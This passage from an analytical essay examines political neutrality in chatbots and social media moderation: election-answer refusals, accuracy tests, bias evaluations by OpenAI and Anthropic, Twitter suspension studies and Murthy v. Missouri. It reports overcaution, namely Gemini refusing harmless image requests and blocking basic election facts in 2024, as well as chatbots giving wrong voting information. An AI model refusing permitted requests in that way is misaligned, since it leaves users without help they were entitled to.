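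### Chatbots that decline and chatbots that take no side

Google came closest to a plain refusal to judge in March 2024, when it restricted what Gemini would say about elections. A user who asked about Joe Biden or Donald Trump got a message that Gemini was still learning how to answer and a suggestion to try Google Search. The restriction also covered simple factual questions whose answers any newspaper would have printed.

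Google has since moved away from this. Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode were answering election questions by June 2026. Google's default search page still left AI content out of its election results, so whether a user got a generated answer depended on which Google product they opened.

OpenAI does not consider refusal neutral. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, it calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence tacitly supports the prevailing account. Its models should instead take an objective point of view by default. Asked a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, a model should describe the laws, norms and main positions without taking a side. The exception is fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery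 and genocide, which the model should plainly say are wrong.

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI argued that a model should follow its users' instructions within fixed limits. If it instead trained models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, OpenAI said, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This resembles Zuckerberg's position in 2016 but is narrower, because OpenAI was not declining to judge facts. The same post concedes that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves value judgements. Its line on slavery and genocide is also a moral judgement, though few people would dispute it.

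At the end of October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The new version includes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides the future that society should choose.

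Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok, and cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok readily endorses candidates.

### Why abstaining is different for a chatbot

People can still read the tenants' post when Facebook declines to judge its eviction figure, so Zuckerberg could present abstention as the choice that favoured speech. When a chatbot declines to answer, the user gets nothing, so abstention reduces what people can read. The loss is often small because the user may look elsewhere, as Gemini's message suggested. It is larger for someone who finds official websites hard to use and wanted an explanation.

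OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model when they test it for political bias. Bernard doubts that this makes sense, and suggests it reflects the view, now common on the American right, that refusal is censorship. His doubt is reasonable, because a model that refuses every question about either candidate in an election is unhelpful but hasn't favoured one of them. A refusal is evidence of bias when the model answers the same question about the other side.

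Refusal rates can also differ unintentionally between groups of users. In autumn 2026, a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good included voting questions in English and Spanish. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 32% of the Spanish attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that looked only at English might think its chatbot rarely declined to answer.

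Presenting both sides lets a chatbot answer, but it requires more judgement than leaving up a post. One of OpenAI's model answers, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, gives one paragraph to the public services the money could fund and another to the risk that rich people will move away. Someone had to choose those two considerations and leave out others, such as whether governments spend extra revenue well. The answer also doesn't say how many people have moved after past tax rises, so readers can't tell whether giving the risk equal space exaggerates it or the word "could" understates it.

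OpenAI tells its models to give each position attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict, because a view may be popular with voters and poorly supported by research. On rent control, a model that follows opinion polls and one that follows economists would write noticeably different "balanced" answers, and users could not easily tell which they had received.

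From 1949 until 1987, the US fairness doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views, and stations and regulators had to decide which views qualified. Sarah Cen, who led a large study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that people argued about politically fair information on radio, in print and on social media before they argued about it in language models.

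A bad attempt at balance can mislead more than an openly one-sided answer. Proof News' 2024 test, *Seeking Reliable Election Information*, found that Claude had described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had already upheld Biden's win there. By taking no side, the answer left the user less well informed than a plain "no" would have.

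A developer could borrow the method behind Community Notes and train its models towards answers that people on opposing sides both find fair. This would reduce its reliance on its own staff's sense of balance. But X can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, and usually does, whereas a chatbot has to respond to every question, even when no answer satisfies both sides. Raters may also prefer vague answers because they offend nobody. The approach seems most useful for comparing two accurate drafts, and would be a poor way to decide what is accurate.

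### The cost of answering

Despite these drawbacks, refusing to answer does prevent errors. The Innovating for the Public Good test put popular Google searches, in the searchers' own wording, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner reports that in a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. Some of these mistakes were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

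By Gardner's count, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear errors, so whether a voter got a wrong answer depended more on which chatbot they used than on what they asked.

Other tests also found many errors, though they used different questions and standards. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on election procedures. Gemini 3.5 Flash was accurate 84% of the time, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. All six did worse in Spanish, often getting the main fact right but leaving out an exception or detail the voter needed to act on it. Forum AI's test of four chatbots covered elections more broadly, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained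 at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Gardner concludes that AI systems that cannot get simple facts right should not provide them. This is the best argument for Google's 2024 policy, and it does not depend on whether a company is entitled to judge truth. A registration deadline has a correct answer, which election officials publish. A developer that declines to state it is admitting that its product is unreliable, though declining may be the responsible choice.

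Tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, show the trade-off. It regularly gives ten leading chatbots prompts built around known falsehoods. The share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard also found that the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of accurate responses also rose, from 51% to 65%.

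The end of refusals explains only part of the increase in falsehoods. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the falsehood in response to 18% of all prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false. A year later, 35% of their answers were false. NewsGuard attributed much of this increase to the chatbots' greater use of web search, which led them to unreliable sites. NewsGuard writes some of its prompts to imitate people who want to spread a falsehood, so ordinary users should see a lower rate.

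Developers have started to rely on outsiders for information about voting procedures, as Facebook did for fact-checking in 2016. Since October 2026 ChatGPT has drawn on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, and it shows vote counts from the Associated Press, according to OpenAI. This should cause less trouble than fact-checking did, because both parties can look up a voting deadline, even if they may dislike it. It will not help with questions such as whether rent control works, because no official has the answer.

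Few people ask a chatbot outright how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue.

Some users do press for a recommendation, and neutrality becomes harder to define once they explain what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude to find respected progressive groups and suggest how to vote strategically. Claude first gave her voter guides, then advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Pratt finished behind both. Claude took her goal as given and predicted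 which vote would serve it. That prediction could have been wrong, but if Claude had refused, she would have had to guess on her own.

Such requests are more common where voters know least. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or making a choice in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. A voter who gets a refusal about a Senate race can find dozens of articles, but for a county judge there may be one local news story and a campaign website, so the refusal does more harm. However, the model has as little information as the voter, and a voter with nothing to check its answer against is unlikely to notice a mistake.

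## Accusations of political bias, from Twitter suspensions to chatbot answers

American conservatives have long complained that social media moderators punish them more than liberals. Moderators did punish them more often, at least on Twitter in 2020 and 2021, but people disagree about why.

### Whom Twitter suspended after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, published in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known study of this question. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the election in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

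The researchers also looked at which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, ranging from mainstream newspapers to fake news. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so the researchers also had a politically balanced group of ordinary Americans rate the sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

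The result held even when only Republicans' ratings were counted, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. The 970 lay raters gave fairly high marks to the New York Post, whose laptop story Twitter had blocked, and their lowest marks to obscure sites such as Before It's News, so they were not hostile to right-leaning papers in general.

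Mosleh and his colleagues conclude that the gap in suspensions is not by itself evidence of bias, because the two groups behaved differently. They don't claim to have ruled out bias.

### How an even rule produces uneven results

Suppose 10,000 accounts campaign for the rent control measure and 10,000 campaign against it. The platform suspends accounts that share false housing figures. By the day of the vote, it has suspended 1,600 accounts on the tenants' side and 400 on the landlords' side, and the tenants' groups say this proves bias. Different explanations fit these totals. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the tenants' side, then the landlords'.

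| Explanation | Accounts that shared false figures | Accounts that broke the rule as written | Rule-breakers suspended | Total suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | 4,000 / 1,000 | 4,000 / 1,000 | 40% / 40% | 1,600 / 400 |
| Biased moderators | 2,500 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 2,500 | 64% / 16% | 1,600 / 400 |
| Lopsided rule | 4,000 / 4,000 | 4,000 / 1,000 | 40% / 40% | 1,600 / 400 |

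A lopsided rule might cover false figures about evictions, which tenants' groups like to cite, but few of the false figures about construction that landlords prefer. Even if moderators enforce the rule evenly, the tenants have a fair complaint.

The gap in suspensions can also be much larger than the difference in behaviour. Suppose the platform suspends only accounts that share at least five false figures in a month. Tenant-side accounts share two on average and landlord-side accounts share one, with random variation around those averages (a Poisson distribution). About 527 of the 10,000 tenant-side accounts will reach five, compared with about 37 of the landlord-side accounts. The tenant side shares twice as many false figures but gets about fourteen times as many suspensions. A seemingly cautious policy of suspending only the worst offenders may therefore produce the most lopsided record.

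David Rand, one of Mosleh's co-authors, told Jackson (2025) that their simulations showed the same pattern in the Twitter data. He said even a politically neutral policy would have suspended the Trump group at a much higher rate. His comments appear in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, which collects replies from fourteen scholars and research teams.

However, as Reason points out, nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these particular accounts, and sharing links to low-quality news sites is only an indirect measure of rule-breaking. The study's nine months also included Twitter's mass bans after the attack on the Capitol, which may account for some of the difference in suspensions. Different behaviour probably explains a large part of that difference, but the data cannot show that moderators treated similar accounts alike.

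### Who defines "low quality", who writes the rules and who applies them

Flam reports in *Why it's getting harder to study, combat fake news* that the New York Post accused the study's researchers of producing "fake science" to justify censorship. That charge is hard to reconcile with the ratings by Republicans, but critics have more careful objections.

One objection is about who defines misinformation. Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University think different behaviour probably explains the gap, but they told Jackson why many observers remain unconvinced. If the people who classify misinformation are biased, research that uses their classifications will make biased moderation look fair. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, reduces the issue to "who decides?" in a Washington Free Beacon article about NewsGuard's ratings of news sources. The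 Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans. AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news outlets, makes a similar complaint about the Global Disinformation Index, another rating group. AllSides says the index confuses political bias with unreliability and does not disclose its reviewers' own leanings.

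Donations are a reason to check the ratings, but they don't show that the ratings are wrong. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) reports that an analysis of NewsGuard's database found an inherent bias unlikely. It attributes the lower scores on the right to the large number of untrustworthy right-wing sites in the United States. A critic could answer that this explanation also depends on someone's judgment of which sites are trustworthy.

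Community Notes can help avoid that objection because it requires agreement between raters who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed on X between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on Republicans' posts. If partisan volunteers had caused this imbalance, the agreement requirement should have reduced it, but among the notes that met the requirement, the share rose to 70%, or 2.3 Republican posts for every Democratic one.

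Republicans were not more numerous on X, either, as Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample. That comparison is a little loose, because the sample covered every subject and volunteers tend to notice posts that spread widely. But Renault and colleagues also found that, after controlling for topic and the author's follower count, a note on a Republican's post was more likely to pass. This is the strongest evidence that the difference in behaviour is real.

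Counting links to unreliable news sites doesn't answer the objection about which rules a company writes. Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025) reported that when Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking, he also dropped restrictions on subjects "like immigration and gender", calling those restrictions "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Twitter had a similar rule from 2018, which barred users from deliberately calling a transgender person by their former name or sex. People who wanted the rule saw it as protection from harassment. For people who reject the idea of gender identity, it banned the ordinary way of stating their position, while their opponents faced no equivalent ban. This is an example of the lopsided rule in the table, and whether it is unfair depends on what one thinks of its purpose.

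Critics also suspect moderators of using their discretion unevenly. Many posts fall near the edge of a rule, and a moderator may be quicker to see a threat in a joke from the other political side. Zuckerberg announced that Meta would move its US review team from California to Texas, where he said there was less concern about the staff's bias. Twitter's decision on the laptop is the critics' best example, since the head of trust and safety had doubted that the story broke a rule, but one case can't establish a pattern. The International Justice Clinic and ARTICLE 19's *Comment of the International Justice Clinic*, a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, says no scientific evidence shows that moderators act out of hostility to conservatives. It also calls the companies' decision-making opaque and prone to error. That opacity makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, because the evidence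 that could reveal such hostility is mostly in the companies' own records.

### Ranking that favoured the right

The evidence on ranking points the other way. When Twitter introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared those users with a group on the personalised timeline. They scored a party at 0% if its politicians' tweets were equally likely to reach people on both timelines, and at 100% if ranking doubled the tweets' reach.

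In six of the seven countries studied, Twitter's ranking boosted the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The boost was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in the United Kingdom. Only Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally got a smaller boost than moderate ones.

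However, when Huszár and colleagues compared politicians one by one, party made no significant difference to how much ranking helped them. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles the audience of every politician in two parties. If one party's politicians all gain the same new viewers and the other's gain different ones, the second party gains many more viewers overall. So Twitter's ranking favoured the right in parties' combined reach, but it did not help the typical right-wing politician significantly more than others.

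The researchers could not say what caused the difference. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, suggested to Jackson that conservatives may have been better at using Twitter. Mosleh's team gives the same kind of explanation for the suspensions. Anyone who treats the 4.4-to-one gap in suspensions as proof of bias against conservatives should, by the same reasoning, treat the Canadian figures as proof of bias in their favor. It is more consistent to say that neither gap proves intent and that a company should have to explain both.

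### Google's images of people

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people. Users soon found that it depicted German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian, and America's founding fathers as men of various races. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people while fulfilling the same requests for other groups. Google disabled the generation of pictures of people on 22 February and began restoring the feature in August.

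Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of a footballer probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But it had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of the responses were biased and "completely unacceptable".

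Image generators learn from pictures on the web, and without correction they may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. Google had tried to correct for this in Gemini, but its correction treated similar requests differently according to race. Conservatives had spent years citing suspension counts to argue that technology companies secretly treated similar cases differently. With Gemini, anyone could type two similar prompts and post the pictures. Although nobody had asked Gemini to argue for anything, many people took the images as evidence of Google's politics and began to suspect Gemini's written answers too.

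### Outside tests of slant in written answers

In *Measuring perceived slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. The respondents made 180,126 judgements about which way the answers leaned. They judged the kind of answer that users actually get, whereas earlier researchers often gave chatbots multiple-choice political quizzes, which few real users do.

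Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a leftward slant in almost every model's answer, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

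A reader can perceive slant in a plain statement of fact, so this method might penalise a model for being right. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because they mostly chose topics that depend on values and because members of both parties saw the slant. They still advise companies not to rely on perception alone. Developers can reduce some of the slant with a one-sentence instruction. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, people rated them as less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

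The Washington Post built on this study in June 2026 by testing whether six newer models gave arguments from one side or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and only right-leaning ones just once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so in half its answers, which suggests that a developer's politics don't fully determine a model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

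That last example shows a difficulty with counting sides, since many readers would not think less of a model that offered no argument for conquest. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. But GPT-5.5 also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Scientific evidence can't settle those questions, so it doesn't justify giving only one side.

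### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

OpenAI had announced much better results eight months earlier. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from an angry liberal one through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

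- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models cut bias by about 30%. The models showed almost no bias when answering neutral prompts and moderate bias when answering charged ones. Angry liberal prompts produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

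OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. That share is small partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic tests for political bias with paired requests from opposing sides. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it sent six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, asking for essays, stories, jokes and analysis, among other things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether both answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported. It separately recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

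Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also said it was working on a broader review with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University.

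Both companies used their own models as graders, which raises Hamilton's question about who decides. Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between models is limited evidence, though, because they may share a blind spot. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised far-left articles 19.2% of the time but far-right ones only 2.0%. Placing an article on a political scale is harder than comparing two essays, but a company that relies on a model's judgement should know about this weakness.

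The graders also differed over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. If one user asks for an essay against rent control and gets it, while another asks for an essay in favor and gets a polite overview of the debate, the second user has received less help. A grader that looks mainly for a neutral tone will miss that difference.

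Anthropic's comparison of Claude with rival models is less reliable than Claude's own score. Anthropic ran Claude with the system prompt that tells it to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it says such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test also covered mainly US politics and assessed only one reply to each prompt.

### Why a high score and a finding of slant can both be right

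The developers' tests and the Post's test seem to contradict each other, at least at first sight.

| Company | Even-handedness in the 2025 test by Anthropic | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's 2026 test, from The Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
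| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The Post tested later versions, which may explain some of the difference. But a single model could get both results, because the tests apply different standards. Suppose a renter asks for an essay in favour of rent control, a landlord asks for one against it, and the model writes both equally well. It would get full marks for even-handedness on one test. If a third person then asks whether the city should adopt rent control and the model lists only the benefits, the Post would count that answer as one-sided, however good the two essays were.

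A model can also seem slanted when it mentions both sides. It might support the tenants' case with a moving example and the landlords' case with a dry sentence about supply. Both sides would count as present under the Post's test, but readers like those Westwood and colleagues recruited might well notice the difference. Or the model might describe both positions with equal care and then report accurately that most economists think rent control reduces construction. A tenant could see this as leaning right. Removing that sentence would make the answer look more neutral, but the reader would learn less.

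A difference in standards is a better explanation for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic deliberately leaves whether an answer gives the other side out of its main score, since a persuasive essay doesn't have to. It measures this separately, and found that fewer than half of Opus 4.1's answers acknowledged an opposing view. But OpenAI lists one-sided coverage among its five faults, so by its own definition an answer that gives only the case for higher taxes is biased unless the user asked for that case alone. A difference in standards therefore cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 may have been worse than GPT-5, the Post's questions may have pushed the models towards a verdict, or OpenAI's grader may have been lenient.

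Google did best and OpenAI worst among these four companies in both tests, and respondents in the 2025 study also placed them at opposite ends. Since three methods with different weaknesses produced this same result, the difference between the two companies is unlikely to come from the choice of method. The gaps between Google, xAI and Anthropic on even-handedness are too small to mean anything.

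No standard is the obvious choice for every use. Equal help matters most when people ask for advocacy, as a campaign volunteer might. Mentioning both sides matters more when someone asks an open question and will read only one answer. Perceived slant shows whether people on both sides are likely to trust the product, but training a model on perception alone would teach it to avoid unwelcome facts. When Hall wrote *AI's Political Architecture*, the federal order against "woke AI" had not settled which standard to use, because the government had not yet said how to define or measure ideological bias.

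### What testers can do with a chatbot

The old argument about equal treatment and equal results has carried over to chatbots almost unchanged. A developer can say that it applies one standard to every request, and a critic can reply that most of the answers still lean left. The critics' question about definitions carries over too, because whoever picks the topics for a bias test influences its result. An accurate model would look left-leaning on a test with many questions about vaccines and climate science, but might look right-leaning on one with many questions about rent control and nuclear power.

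The social media companies' best defence is harder for AI developers to use. Twitter could say that it suspended more conservatives because more of them shared unreliable news. When a tester sends a model two requests that differ only in which side they favour, neither side has behaved worse, so the developer has to explain any difference in the answers by pointing to the model or the evidence on the topic. In ordinary use, however, the two sides may behave differently. If liberals send ChatGPT more angry prompts than conservatives do, OpenAI's results suggest that liberals will get more biased answers, even though the model follows the same rules for everyone.

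Outsiders never had such a good test for platforms. Fil Menczer's team at Indiana University came close in 2019, when it ran neutral automated accounts on Twitter for five months, as he told Jackson. The accounts saw different material depending on whom they first followed, and the researchers found no evidence that the platform was biased. But they were testing what users saw, and learned little about whom moderators punished. To study that, a researcher needs the posts that moderators removed and similar ones that they left up. The EU now makes platforms file their reasons for each decision in a public database, but the database doesn't include the posts. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, could measure ranking only because the company had kept its comparison group for years.

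By contrast, Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so a sceptic can rerun the test, change the topics or use a different grader. But developers can also train their models to do well on published prompts without making them more balanced elsewhere. Testers can reduce that risk by writing new pairs of prompts and keeping them private.

Matched prompts also miss some complaints about bias. Conservatives quoted in Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized* object that chatbots draw on left-leaning news outlets. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test, so its scores don't measure this. A tester could check by asking current political questions and recording which outlets a chatbot cites. But someone would then have to decide which outlets are left-leaning and which are reliable, which would reopen the dispute over NewsGuard's ratings.

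## Murthy v. Missouri: government pressure on platforms to remove posts

Some people who thought moderators treated them unfairly also suspected that federal officials were behind it. In 2022, two states and five social media users sued federal officials in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. They objected to jawboning, in which officials informally pressure a private company to change what speech it carries.

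In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned an injunction that the plaintiffs had won. It ruled that these plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to bring the case, and it did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

### What officials asked the platforms to do

The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describe government officials' contacts with platforms in detail, because the plaintiffs obtained officials' emails through the lawsuit and a House committee later got more by subpoena.

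The sharpest exchanges were between the White House and Facebook, and most of them concerned COVID-19 vaccines. In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" about how much posts on its platform discouraged vaccination. Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser on the pandemic, told the company that the White House had been "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Flaherty asked why Facebook had not removed a video in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson questioned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Facebook answered that the video did not qualify for removal but that it would demote it. Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", referring to the attack on the Capitol.

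The White House also pressured platforms publicly. On 5 May its press secretary, Jen Psaki, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and added that President Biden supported a robust antitrust programme. On 15 July the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory urging platforms to redesign their algorithms and penalise repeat offenders. The next day Biden said that social media platforms were "killing people". Four days later the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post. In August Facebook told the Surgeon General's office that it would tighten its COVID-19 policies.

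The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a calmer relationship with the companies, which began in early 2020 when Facebook asked the agency for reliable information about the virus to post. The CDC later held meetings with several platforms, where it told them which false claims were spreading and gave examples of posts. The platforms often asked the agency to check specific claims.

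The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) communicated with the platforms about elections. The FBI warned companies about false voting information and foreign influence campaigns. Until mid-2022, CISA forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation to the platforms, usually with a note that it would neither reward nor punish a company for how it responded.

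### From the first injunction to the Supreme Court

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022. Three doctors who had criticised pandemic policy joined as plaintiffs that August, along with Jim Hoft, who runs the news website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who campaigned in Louisiana against mask and vaccine mandates.

On 4 July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred officials at several agencies from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing" platforms to remove protected speech. Read literally, the order would have stopped a CDC doctor from politely asking YouTube to take down a video promoting a false cure.

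Later that year the Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed the order so that it barred officials only from acting to "coerce or significantly encourage" removals. It found that the White House, acting with the Surgeon General's office, had probably coerced the platforms, and so had the FBI. It found that the CDC and CISA had probably encouraged the platforms to an unlawful degree without coercing them. The Supreme Court put the injunction on hold and took the case.

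### Why the plaintiffs could not sue

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The plaintiffs had difficulty showing standing because they had sued government officials over posts that Facebook and Twitter had restricted.

The plaintiffs also wanted a court order covering future conduct rather than compensation for past harm. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, therefore asked whether there was a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict a plaintiff's speech because of the actions of one of these officials.

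Past restrictions counted only as evidence of what might happen next, and a plaintiff relying on them had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform had then restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning had been looser. Because officials had run a long pressure campaign and platforms had suppressed the views those officials disliked, it concluded that the officials were probably partly responsible for every such decision.

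Barrett rejected this because the platforms had their own reasons to act. Facebook had removed false health claims since 2018 and false COVID-19 cures since January 2020. If a company deletes posts on a subject in 2020, hears from the White House in 2021 and deletes more in 2022, the later deletions may be due to the White House or to the company's existing rule. The platforms also consulted outside experts, and they sometimes told the White House that a post it had flagged didn't break their rules.

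When the Court checked the plaintiffs one by one, most of the links failed on dates or details.

| Plaintiff | A restriction the plaintiff relied on | Why the Court found the link too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri and Louisiana | Facebook flagged and demoted a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine | The states never said when, so it could have happened before Facebook discussed the subject with the CDC |
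| The doctors | Twitter and LinkedIn restricted posts about vaccines and immunity | The emails they cited were between the White House and Facebook, and no evidence showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn |
| Jim Hoft | Twitter acted against a post with photos of Hunter Biden | Twitter applied its rule on intimate images, and the account belonged to Hoft's brother |
| Jill Hines | Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021 | The White House had suggested that Facebook stop recommending such groups, which is different from deleting them, and Facebook said it had already stopped |

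Hines had the strongest case. In May 2022, for instance, Facebook restricted her account over an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, a year after the CDC had warned the company about unsupported claims of side effects. But Facebook had begun to limit the reach of her pages in October 2020, before its contacts with the White House and most of its contacts with the CDC.

Even if she could trace one restriction to officials, she still had to show a risk of more. By the time she joined the case, the White House was sending platforms few messages about COVID-19, and the CDC had stopped meeting with them. Hoft's fear about the FBI would come true only if he posted something that matched a false claim the FBI was tracking, the FBI pressed a platform to remove such posts, and the platform removed his at least partly because of the FBI. The Court gave no numbers, but if each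 step had an even chance, all three would happen only about one time in eight.

Barrett also doubted that an injunction would help. Facebook was still restricting Hines's posts in spring 2023, as the White House was winding down its pandemic team. In this case, a court could only order officials to stop pressing Facebook, so Facebook would have been free to keep rules it had adopted under earlier pressure.

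Finally, the plaintiffs claimed a right to hear other people whom the platforms had silenced. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad", because any user could then sue over anyone else's deleted post. To sue, a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker. Professors have one, for example, if they invite a foreign scholar to a conference and the government refuses him a visa.

### What the dissent answered

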